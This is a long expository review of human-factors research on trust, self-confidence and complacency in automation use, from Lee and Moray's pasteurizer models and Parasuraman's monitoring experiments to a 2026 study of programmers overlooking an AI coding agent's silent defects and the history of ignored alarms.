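It would also have to record how well operators thought they could do the job themselves. Some of the engineering students used the automatic pump during training and switched to manual control when the experiment began. They failed several times in a row because they had not mastered manual control, then rated their trust in the pump very low and went back to automatic control. Their reliance on the pump rose while their trust in it fell, which makes sense only if they had come to trust themselves even less than they trusted the pump.

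## Lee and Moray's studies of changing trust and self-confidence, 1992 to 1994

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray modelled how operators' trust in a machine changes as it succeeds and fails, but trust alone did not explain when operators chose automatic control. In 1994, they wrote a formula comparing operators' trust in the machine with their confidence in working by hand. Both articles are based on the four experiments in Lee's doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, which Moray supervised.

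### Sixty runs and two faults

In the 1992 experiment, participants ran a simulated pasteurizer with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the procedure in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants completed ten training runs and 50 experimental runs over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each run. On runs 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

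The faults were fairly large. The errors averaged 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent, with random variation around the average, according to Raeth and Reising's *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (1998), a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray reviewed. With a 30 percent fault, an operator who asked for 20 litres a second might get about 14 or 26.

Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Lee found that the effects of both brief and continuous faults were spread over several runs, so the operators' trust did not recover as soon as the pump worked again.

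Regaining trust slowly can be sensible. Suppose an operator thinks there is an even chance that the pump is still faulty, and that a faulty pump would work properly in 60 percent of runs. The chance that it is still faulty drops only to 38 percent after one good run and to 18 percent after three, so an operator who trusted the pump fully after one good run would be trusting it too soon.

### The time-series model of trust

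Lee and Moray first used ordinary regression to predict trust from the plant's performance and any fault in the current run. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, point out that these equations ignored everything that had happened before. Lee and Moray therefore added the previous run. With the weights that Raeth and Reising report, multiplied out, the model is:

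T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is the operator's trust after run t, from 1 to 10, and T(t−1) is their trust after the run before.
- P(t) and P(t−1) are the plant's performance in the two runs, meaning its output as a percentage of its input.
- F(t) and F(t−1) are the sizes of any faults in the two runs, coded from 1 for a 15 percent fault to 4 for a 35 percent fault, with 0 for no fault.
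- a(t) is a random disturbance that covers all other influences.

F(t−1) has a plus sign because it corrects for the first term, which by itself would carry 57 percent of the trust lost after a fault over to the next run. With the correction, about 17 percent of the loss remains one run later.

The weights also show how a brief fault differs from a lasting one. In the calculation below, the pump develops a 35 percent fault, but the operator keeps performance at 80 percent throughout.

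| Run | Trust if the fault lasts one run | Trust if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| First run with the fault | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Second run | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Third run | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Fourth run | 8.9 | 5.2 |

If the fault continued indefinitely, trust would settle at about 5. Faults usually also spoil some milk, which lowers performance. A 20-point drop in performance would lower trust by another 1.2 points in the same run.

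A simpler rule, invented here as an illustration, shows the inertia of trust more clearly. Both quantities are on a scale from 0 to 100:

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × performance

Trust starts at 90. Performance drops to 50 for one run, and trust falls to 78. Performance then returns to 90, but trust rises only to 81.6 after the first good run and 84.1 after the second. Trust takes seven good runs to return to within one point of 90.

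Moray told Raeth and Reising that looking further back than the previous run did not improve the model's fit. Operators' trust after the previous run already reflects the runs before it, so this result doesn't mean that they forget older runs.

#### Limits of the fitted weights

The weights come from one experiment. The fault codes treat the step from 15 to 20 percent as equal to the one from 20 to 30 percent, although the second is twice as large. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that Lee and Moray did not test why trust should be a simple sum of these terms. They also doubt that the equation applies elsewhere, since it needs measures of performance and faults like those in the pasteurizer.

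The weight the model gives to earlier trust also depends on the length of a run. Raeth and Reising wanted to predict fighter pilots' trust and updated the model every 12 seconds of an imaginary mission, but Lee told them that he had derived it from six-minute intervals. If trust keeps 57 percent of its earlier value over six minutes, it should keep about 98 percent over 12 seconds. With the original weight, trust would change far too fast unless something else in the model slowed it down. Raeth and Reising partly slowed it by replacing the previous value with an average of several past values, but they based the averaging method on their reading of the literature and did not fit it to pilots' ratings.

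### Do failures count for more than successes?

Yang and colleagues cite Lee and Moray's experiments as evidence that failures change trust more than successes do. In their own experiment, 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, a participant chose a picture, saw an automated aid's suggestion, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. The aid's failures again changed trust more than its successes did.

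However, people may not be giving failures extra weight. The illustration above weights good and bad runs equally, yet trust falls by 12 points after the bad run and rises by only 3.6 after the next good one. This happens because the run at 50 percent is much further from what the operator expects than the run at 90 percent.

The same pattern in the picture task follows from arithmetic. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time succeeds four times as often as it fails, so for trust to stay level over many trials, each failure must lower it four times as much as each success raises it. To find out whether people have a real bias, researchers would have to compare successes and failures that were equally surprising.

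*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that can represent such a bias by switching between several linear equations, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. This is useful if the bias is real, but the extra equations could also fit a pattern that a single equation with memory would explain.

### Why trust did not predict the choice of control

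In Lee and Moray's 1992 study of 18 participants, operators who trusted the automation more used it slightly less, if anything. Patton's *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), in a table of earlier results, lists three correlations between trust and use from the study of −0.23, −0.18 and −0.17. If trust decided reliance, these correlations should have been positive.

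The correlations could be negative by chance. With 18 people, an observed correlation of −0.2 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.3, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely.

One reason is that a trust rating describes only the automatic mode, and the operator can also work by hand. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in an automatic pump at 7 out of 10. The first rates their own skill at 9 and works by hand, while the second rates theirs at 4 and uses the automatic mode. Their trust ratings are equal, so they can't explain the different choices. A fault in the pump itself may also make both options worse, since manual commands go to the same pump. In that case, a fall in trust gives the operator no reason to switch.

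### Trust minus self-confidence

In the second experiment of the thesis, Lee related operators' use of the automatic controllers to both trust and self-confidence. The 1994 article gave the relationship as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

U(t) = k U(t−1) + w [T(t) − S(t)] + b + a(t)

U(t) is how much the operator uses an automatic controller in run t, as a percentage. T(t) is trust in the controller, and S(t) is self-confidence in manual control. The weight w determines how strongly the difference between trust and self-confidence affects use. The persistence k represents the operator's tendency to stay in the current mode. The bias b is the individual operator's general leaning towards automatic or manual control, and a(t) is again a random disturbance.

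An invented example illustrates persistence and bias. Two operators each rate their self-confidence at 80 out of 100 and their trust at 60. After the controller improves, both raise their trust to 90. Both have a persistence of 0.6 and a weight of 0.4, but one has a bias of 10 and the other 30.

| Run | Trust minus self-confidence | Use with a bias of 10 | Use with a bias of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
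| Before the improvement | −20 | 5% | 55% |
| First run after it | +10 | 17% | 67% |
| Second run | +10 | 24% | 74% |
| Third run | +10 | 29% | 79% |
| Eventually | +10 | 35% | 85% |

Neither operator switches to the controller as soon as their trust exceeds their self-confidence. Before the improvement, the second operator, with a trust of 60, used the controller more than the first ever will with a trust of 90. Each operator's use rises with their own trust, but a researcher who compared the two could conclude that trust hardly matters.

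#### How well the rule fitted

In Lee's second experiment, the model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. The fit is close, but these figures are for the whole model, including the individual biases. Any model with a bias or persistence term would perfectly fit an operator who runs a pump by hand in every session, whatever the operator's ratings of trust and self-confidence. Showing how much the ratings add requires comparing the full model with one that keeps the bias and persistence terms but leaves out trust and self-confidence.

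In the third experiment, the model also described operators' choices under different fault conditions, so it applied beyond one set of data. The experiment also showed that the biases Lee had estimated from operators' choices corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. Without that link, the biases could have reflected only whatever the ratings failed to explain.

In the fourth experiment, Lee studied what operators looked at. He found that they checked untrusted automation more often. He also calculated how likely they were to go from one piece of information to another, for example from a pump's flow to the level in a vat. Certain patterns went with poor performance, so two operators may check equally often but differ in how useful their checking is.

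#### Problems with subtracting one rating from the other

Subtracting one rating from the other gives the same result for an operator who rates both trust and self-confidence at 90 as for one who rates both at 30, though the second may be much readier to ask for help or stop the plant. It also means assuming that a point of trust offsets exactly one point of self-confidence. Raeth and Reising suggested giving the two ratings separate weights, which would let researchers test that assumption.

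The ratings of trust and self-confidence may also overlap. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a correct suggestion raised trust more if the person's own first answer had been wrong. An incorrect suggestion lowered trust more if the first answer had been right, though this effect was marginal. So people seem to judge a machine partly against their own performance. If so, a trust rating already includes some of the comparison in the formula.

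Raeth and Reising applied the rule to simulated pilots. They set a pilot's self-confidence at 100 minus the percentage of danger, so that pilots would hand more work to the computer as danger increased. During the first failure, the experienced pilot gave the automation 29 percent of the work and the inexperienced pilot gave it 41 percent. Raeth and Reising had chosen the weights that produced these figures, so the figures are not evidence of how real pilots would behave. They acknowledged that danger might make some people more confident, and that separate experiments by Victor Riley had found people relying less on unreliable automation when errors could have severe consequences.

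According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, Gao and Lee developed the idea further in 2006. In their model, an operator's preference for automatic over manual control is a weighted average of the earlier preference and new information, plus random variation. The illustration of inertia above applies the same arithmetic to trust.

### Later tests of the rule

Patton reviews several earlier studies that compared trust with self-confidence. Riley and, separately, de Vries and colleagues also found that people used automation more when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence. Wiczorek and Meyer reported in 2019 that people who had more confidence in themselves than in the automation sometimes used the automation anyway. This is consistent with a rule that includes a bias and random variation, but not with one in which people always choose whichever they rate higher.

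Patton's first experiment tested the idea with far more people than Lee and Moray had. Her 155 students did two warehouse jobs at once, dispatching a truck within three seconds of its filling up and matching four-letter package codes. An automatic alert signaled when to dispatch and was right 86 percent of the time. After working with and without the alert, the students chose whether to have it on in the next block. They made this choice once with easy package codes and once with harder ones.

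Students who never turned the alert on had the lowest trust in it, but those who used it once trusted it about as much as those who used it twice. Self-confidence differed across all three groups and was highest among students who never used the alert and lowest among those who used it twice. The difference between trust and self-confidence also differed across all three groups.

On average, the students rated their self-confidence about a point higher than their trust on a ten-point scale, yet they chose the alert in more than half of the cases. This is another reason to include a bias. If switching on an alert has no drawback, even people who think they can manage without it may choose it.

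The students' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They dispatched 57 percent of trucks on time with the harder codes and 63 percent with the easier ones, but neither their self-confidence nor their use of the alert changed significantly. Patton notes that Riley had found no correlation between how accurately people worked by hand and how much they used automation. If people do not notice that they are doing worse, well-calibrated trust in the machine will not make them choose correctly whether to use it.

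When given the choice, students who had first done the job by hand used the alert more than those who had started with it, the opposite of what Patton had expected. Moray and colleagues had reported in 2000 that starting by hand made operators more self-confident, which by Lee and Moray's rule should have made them use the automation less. Perhaps the students who began without the alert learned how hard the job was and so appreciated the help more.

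Patton collected the ratings after the students had made each choice and worked through the next block, to avoid prompting them to think about trust when they decided. But students who had just worked without the alert may have rated it lower to justify their decision, so the results do not show that the ratings caused the choice. In the second of two further experiments, in which people had to identify hostile ships, changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence were also related to use.

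### How well trust ratings predict reliance

Patton also averaged 25 correlations between people's ratings of trust and their use of automation or acceptance of its advice. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in use. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from Muir and Moray's pasteurizer research, as did one of −0.16, and each was based on six people. Some studies contributed several correlations from the same participants, so the 25 are not all independent.

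Patton and Wickens (2024) reached a similar conclusion in their review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*. The average correlation between trust and use across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability increased both trust and use, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as use.

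These findings are compatible with the close fit of Lee's model. The average of 0.15 comes from comparing different people, who differ in self-confidence, bias and how they use a rating scale. Lee's model follows the same operators from run to run and allows for their biases. Persistence could also explain why use rises more slowly than trust when a machine improves, as in the example of the two operators.

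A survey of trust is therefore a poor way to predict which members of a control-room crew will rely too much on an automatic controller. Repeated ratings from the same crew are more useful because they can show whether the operators have noticed the controller getting better or worse.

Trust was more closely related to how much people looked at the automation. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, but this average came from only a few studies. The result fits Lee's fourth experiment and suggests that trust may affect how closely operators watch a machine more than whether they switch it on.

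The task can affect operators' use of automation more than their trust or self-confidence does. The Army aviators tested by Ranes and colleagues were more likely to hand over tracking and resource management than other tasks, regardless of how much they trusted the automation. Using the automation for 10 percent more of the time was associated with a score about one point higher, but it did not make the work feel easier.

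*The dynamics of trust* describes two simulated process-control experiments that compared automation with human partners. In the first, trust was related to how people allocated tasks, but less strongly when the partner was human.

### The same ratings with AI advice

Researchers now apply these ideas to AI systems that recommend answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment that relates the trust people report after one problem to whether they accept the AI's recommendation on the next. The experiment counts only problems on which a person's first answer differs from the AI's, because someone who already agreed may not have relied on the AI. The hypotheses were that people would accept more wrong advice when their trust was high and reject more correct advice when it was low.

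Here people give the rating before they make the choice, so they cannot adjust the rating to justify that choice. But something else, such as an unusually hard set of problems, could still affect both.

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) examines self-confidence, the other half of Lee and Moray's comparison. It covers how much deliberately raising or lowering people's self-confidence could improve the decisions they make with AI. The researchers divide decisions into those made with high and low self-confidence, and compare how often people accept the AI's correct and incorrect predictions in each group.

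This example of the calculation uses invented figures. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Confident people accept 60 percent of its correct predictions and 30 percent of its wrong ones, while unconfident people accept 85 percent and 60 percent. If responding correctly means accepting a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one, confident people do so in 62 cases and unconfident people in 76. People who were unconfident whenever the AI was right and confident whenever it was wrong would respond correctly in 82.

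However, a designer would have to know which predictions were wrong to reach 82, and could then correct them. The calculation also assumes that people whose confidence has been lowered will behave like people who were unconfident to begin with. Telling people how well they have done is a more practical way to change their self-confidence, because it does not require anyone to know in advance when the machine will fail. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how such feedback affects ratings of trust and self-confidence when the automation's reliability changes.

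## Experiments on missed automation failures, 1989 to 1996

People tend to look less at automation they trust, but they do not always miss failures as a result. Researchers could not tell from incident reports whether reliable automation makes people miss its failures, but in a laboratory they could plant failures and count how often people noticed them. Between 1989 and 1993, two research groups did this and came to opposite conclusions.

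### An air traffic aid that missed two conflicts

In the 1980s the FAA was planning computer aids that would warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft might collide. The planners admitted that the aids would miss some problems, so controllers would have to stay alert for those. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) tested whether people with such an aid still notice the conflicts it misses.

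Forty university students with no experience of air traffic control each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. It showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths, with the altitude and speed of each printed beside it. About every three minutes, either three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to see, or two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which participants could spot only by comparing the numbers. If nobody responded, the change disappeared after 90 seconds.

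Half of the students worked without help. The others had an aid that displayed a message when two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude. The experimenters had programmed it to miss two conflicts, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end, so it detected 22 of the 24 conflicts, or about 92 percent.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Detections of the two conflicts, out of 40 | 35 | 36 |
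| Average detection time, early conflict | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Average detection time, late conflict | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Thackray and Touchstone predicted that students with the aid would search less, and so miss more of these conflicts and take longer to find the rest. They also expected the gap between the groups to widen during the session. Instead, the detection rates were almost equal, and the difference in detection time was statistically reliable only for the early conflict. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that the aid had not made people less alert.

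The researchers thought their instructions might explain this result. They had told the students with the aid that it would miss a few conflicts and that backing it up was an important part of their job. In the researchers' experience, students took these simulations seriously and often behaved as if they were controlling real aircraft. After the experiment, both groups reported similar effort and attentiveness.

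The early conflict is better evidence for complacency than this conclusion suggests. Students with the aid took twice as long on average to notice the conflict as those without it. Their times varied widely, and some were extremely long, so the aid may have slowed a few people greatly and most people hardly at all. By the late conflict, the students with the aid had already noticed one of its mistakes and had a reason to watch it more closely. The gap closed mainly because the students without the aid had become slower, probably from fatigue.

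The nearly equal detection rates are also weak evidence that the aid did no harm. Everyone in both groups noticed the early conflict, so the comparison depends on the late one, which 15 of 20 students noticed with the aid and 16 of 20 without it. With groups this small, the aid could have lowered the detection rate by up to about 30 percentage points or raised it by up to about 20.

Thackray and Touchstone were also cautious. They wrote that complacency may not be a significant problem when people monitor with an aid for fairly short periods. But they expected real aids to fail much less often than theirs. They said that definitive answers might require long field studies in which experimenters introduced rare errors into real or highly realistic work.

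### Constant and changing reliability

Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America in Washington gave people more to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. The first had already appeared in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy.

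In that experiment, 24 adults did a simulated flight task with three parts on one computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. For the third part, an automatic routine monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge moved out of its normal range. If the routine detected this, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

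Every participant completed four half-hour sessions, each with three ten-minute blocks. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant at either 87.5 or 56 percent (14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in each block). For the rest, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The experimenters switched the routine off in the last two blocks.

Parasuraman and colleagues based their prediction on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People sometimes accept a first impression without thinking, then fail to reconsider it when they meet the same thing again. The researchers expected people to form such an impression of a routine that always performed equally well, even if it performed poorly, but to keep an open mind if its reliability changed. The two groups should therefore start out equal and then diverge.

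The groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, people whose routine changed in reliability caught more than 80 percent of its failures, while those whose routine had constant reliability continued to miss many. The constant-reliability group improved when the routine stopped working altogether but never caught up.

In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently whether the routine's reliability was constant or changing. The pointers were therefore easy enough to see, and constant reliability impaired monitoring only when people also had other work.

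Parasuraman and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the first result. Both groups had detected malfunctions equally well when they practised by hand. The number of failures also mattered little, since people who had to catch seven in each block did no better than those who had to catch two. People whose automation changed in reliability kept up their tracking and fuel management, so they did not seem to watch the gauges at the expense of those tasks. This last finding bears on whether the misses prove complacency, which researchers disputed after 2000.

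The similar results for the two constant levels do not support Wiener and Curry's conjecture that intermediate reliability is especially dangerous. They are also very weak evidence against it, because both levels were far below the reliability of most cockpit equipment and, if the experimenters divided people equally, only about six worked at each level.

An invented example shows why poor monitoring can go unnoticed while the automation works. Suppose a routine detects 87.5 percent of malfunctions by itself. One operator catches 30 percent of those it misses, and another catches 80 percent. With the routine, the first operator's total is about 91 percent and the second's is 97.5 percent. A manager might consider both figures acceptable, but if the routine stops working, they drop to 30 and 80 percent.

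### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differed in almost every part of their design, including what they compared.

| | Thackray and Touchstone | Parasuraman and colleagues, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | An aid or no aid | Constant or changing reliability |
| Failures to catch | Two in two hours | Two or seven in every ten minutes, until the routine stopped |
| Time to respond | 90 seconds | 10 seconds |
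| Other work | Spotting Xs among the same numbers | Tracking and fuel management |
| Instructions | Backing up the aid is an important part of the job | Focus on the other two tasks, but catch what the routine misses |
| Length | One two-hour session | Four half-hour sessions |

Competing work is the most convincing explanation, because Parasuraman and colleagues tested it directly and found that the effect disappeared when people had only one task. The air traffic students also had to find Xs, but these appeared in place of the altitudes, so anyone looking for them was already looking at the numbers that could reveal a conflict. In the flight task, however, tracking and fuel management drew people's eyes away from the gauges.

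The instructions probably had a similar effect. One team told participants that backing up the aid was important, while the other told them to concentrate on something else. Neither experiment varied the instructions separately from the tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference the instructions explain. An operator told to focus on tracking may miss a gauge partly because of that instruction and partly because of complacency.

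The results disagree less than the conclusions do, because the experiments had different time limits. A student who took 28 seconds to notice a conflict was still counted as having detected it, whereas the flight task allowed only ten seconds. The same lapse of attention could therefore be recorded as a delay in one experiment and as a miss in the other.

The larger number of failures in the flight task can't explain why people did worse there, since more failures should have given them more reason to check. It did make the measurement more precise, because each person with constant reliability had 20 or 70 failures to catch before the routine stopped, compared with two for each student with the air traffic aid. Session length is an even weaker explanation, since the air traffic students noticed nearly all of the conflicts even though two hours at a radar screen should be more tiring than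 the flight task's half-hour sessions.

The experiments also answer different questions. Thackray and Touchstone asked whether people with an automated aid are worse at catching what it misses than they would be without it. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that people monitor automation less well when its reliability is constant than when it changes. Their participants detected malfunctions well during practice, when they did all three tasks by hand. But the practice lasted only ten minutes, and the experimenters had asked them to pay equal attention to all three tasks. A fuller test would have included a group who did everything by hand for all four sessions.

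### Returning tasks to the operator

Giving operators back the task from time to time is a more practical way to keep them alert than deliberately varying a machine's reliability. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults alternated between ten-minute periods with and without automation of one task. They showed no lasting loss of skill when they returned to manual control.

The experimenters introduced small irregularities into the automation's performance. People reported noticing half of them in the automated tracking, 40 percent in the gauge monitoring and 25 percent in the fuel management. The experimenters did not ask after every block, so that people would not start looking for irregularities. Because the figures depend on memory, they may understate what people saw at the time.

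Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that shifting tasks between the computer and the operator improved operators' monitoring of automation, whether a model or the operator's own performance determined the shifts. This is another reason to follow Bainbridge's advice about regular periods of manual control.

### A questionnaire for complacency

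Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire to identify people who might be more prone to complacency than others. They distinguished the potential for complacency, which is an attitude, from complacent behaviour. In their view, an overconfident pilot may monitor well until overconfidence is combined with another factor, such as fatigue or a heavy workload.

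They wrote 100 statements about automation, and four readers who knew the incident reports chose 20 of them. Four of the 20 were fillers to check that people answered carefully. The other 16 dealt with everyday machines. One was that automatic landing systems had made air travel safer, and another was that the respondent would choose computer-aided laser surgery to remove a tumour because it was safer than manual surgery. People rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, so totals for the 16 could range from 16 (low potential for complacency) to 80 (high potential).

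The 139 undergraduates scored 57.7 on average, with scores ranging from 40 to 75. When 44 of them answered again three months later, their new scores correlated at 0.87 with their first scores, so the questionnaire measures something stable.

The questionnaire does not compare a person's opinion of a machine with the machine's trustworthiness, so a high score could reflect well-calibrated trust rather than complacency. For example, someone who agrees that automatic landing systems have made flying safer may be right.

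Two of the published statistics are also hard to reconcile. Singh and colleagues reported an internal consistency of 0.90, which means that people's answers to the 16 statements rose and fell together closely. If so, one factor should account for at least about 40 percent of the variation in the answers, but the largest factor they found accounts for 19 percent.

*Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993) then tested whether the scores predicted missed failures, using 24 non-pilots who did the flight task. Among people with high scores, those with higher scores tended to catch fewer failures. The correlation was −0.42, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in that group. If the group was half of the participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.2. Singh called the relationship modest. People who reported feeling energetic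 caught more failures at first when reliability was constant, but introverts and extroverts did not differ.

A later NASA study found a clearer link between questionnaire scores and monitoring. Gawron reports that Prinzel and colleagues (2001) had 40 undergraduates monitor an automated system while they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand. Those who scored above the median on the questionnaire were worse at monitoring, but they were also worse at the manual tracking task. Scores had a correlation of 0.71 with how often participants reported everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts. The questionnaire may therefore have picked out people who are inattentive in general, not just those who expect too much of machines.

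### When failures are rare

The flight experiments can be criticized as unrealistic, because no airline would install a monitoring system that failed 12 times an hour, as even the more reliable constant routine did. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still limit operators' performance after a total failure of automation that had been 99 or 100 percent reliable, but they had not tested such levels.

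Frequent failures remind people to check the automation, so operators who never see one might do worse than the people in the laboratory. But professional operators have training, colleagues and real consequences to keep them careful, so they might do better. More realistic experiments were needed to find out which effect was stronger.

In Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), the automation failed only once in a session. People were more likely to miss the failure if it came late than if it came early, and they detected it less well when they had other tasks. The misses in the earlier experiments were therefore not just a product of frequent failures. The decline with time also suggests that ordinary limits on sustained attention, which Bainbridge had stressed, contribute to what looks like complacency.

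Testing people with a single failure is more realistic, but it yields only one yes-or-no result per person. To have a good chance of showing that automation reduces detection from 80 to 60 percent, an experimenter would need about 80 people in each group. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) used both frequent and single failures in two studies of reliability and trust. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand and monitored several displays for frequent failures, which allow precise comparisons between people. Over three sessions, they also had to detect a single automation failure, which is closer to what a pilot might face.

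Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots on a similar flight task, with low, moderate or high reliability. People missed more malfunctions when the automation's reliability was constant and high. In the 1992 experiment, the level of constant reliability made no difference, but that result is less believable because the sample was smaller. High reliability also reduced people's sense of workload between the first and last sessions, so a growing feeling of overload does not explain the missed malfunctions.

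Automation can also get worse gradually, without an obvious failure. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) describes an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that started out 75 or 90 percent reliable and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percent of its reliability without notice. The analysis estimates how large the loss must be for half of the people to report it within a given number of trials.

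Even a perfectly attentive person would find a small loss of reliability hard to detect. If an aid's reliability drops from 90 to 85 percent, it will make an average of three errors in 20 trials instead of two. But an aid that is still 90 percent reliable will make three or more errors in 20 trials about a third of the time by chance. The evidence is better after 100 trials, when the expected number of errors is 15 instead of 10. An unchanged aid would make 15 or more only about 7 percent of the time. An operator who doesn't report the loss within 20 trials may be waiting for enough evidence.

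### Silent errors by a coding agent

People now supervise AI systems that write computer programs, and researchers can test these supervisors in much the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python supervise an AI agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that an automatic check caught, and in the last two it had a defect that the check did not catch.

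The researchers told participants that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code. Participants still failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The passed check resembles the green light in the flight task, which stayed on even when the automation had missed a fault.

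This agent was far less reliable than the routines of the 1990s, since its code was wrong in four of six tasks. After seeing the results of their first three tasks, participants fixed 51 percent of the silent defects in the rest, up from 28 percent, but their confidence hardly changed. So the feedback may have helped them find errors without helping them judge whether they had found them. Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

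A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task containing it came straight after one with a failed check, but in one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people. If the result holds up, a single success can undo the effect of a failure on how closely people check.

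Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not measure how much longer they spent checking. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the fix rate.

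Many people who missed a defect had made some effort to check the code. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed it, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A count of missed defects would not distinguish them from people who had not checked at all.

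## From ignored alarms to the terms misuse and disuse, 1985 to 1997

While some researchers tested whether reliable automation makes people check too little, others asked why operators ignored alarms, switched them off or insisted on working by hand. An alarm monitors for the operator, so an operator who ignores a good one is relying on automation too little. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley discussed both problems together, calling relying too much on automation "misuse" and relying too little on it "disuse".

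### Warnings that pilots resented

The ground-proximity warning system alerts pilots when they are flying too low or descending too fast. Congress made it mandatory in 1974, and in 1980 Wiener and Curry reported that accidents in which aircraft struck terrain had fallen dramatically in the United States and worldwide. Pilots still often denounced the system because it gave frequent false alarms. Wiener and Curry considered these alarms annoying and potentially dangerous, but judged the system very favourably overall.

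They described one landing in which the system sounded three times and the captain continued the approach. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast, touched down about halfway along it and ran off the far end. Investigators blamed the captain's complete lack of awareness of the aircraft's speed and descent, so it is unclear whether the captain distrusted the warnings or never took them in.

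False alarms can also do harm when crews believe them. A DC-9 was taking off from Denver at about 150 knots when its control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The airspeed and nose angle were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on earlier takeoffs. They still abandoned the takeoff, and the plane overran the runway, injuring some passengers. People don't always ignore an alarm after earlier false ones, especially when ignoring a real one could kill them.

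In 1988 the psychologist Robert Sorkin published a note titled "Why are people turning off our alarms?" *Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997), a report on air traffic control, cites the note when describing operators who mistrust, ignore and turn off alarms after too many false ones. Turning an alarm off is riskier than ignoring it once, because the operator will not hear the next warning even if it is real. When company policy or federal rules require a device that operators don't trust, operators tend to find ways to disable it, which the analyst Satchell called "creative disablement". The rules often forbid this too, so pilots may have to choose between breaking the rules and keeping a device they don't trust.

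### Sensitivity, threshold and rare dangers

Better engineering does not necessarily get rid of false alarms. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines tell a signal from noise, explains why. Suppose a warning device combines its measurements into a single danger score. Scores tend to be higher in dangerous conditions than in safe ones, but the two ranges overlap.

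The device's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average score in danger and the average score in safety, measured in standard deviations. Its threshold, c, is the score above which the alarm sounds, measured here from the average safe score. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then:

share of dangers detected = Φ(d′ − c)

share of safe periods with a false alarm = Φ(−c)

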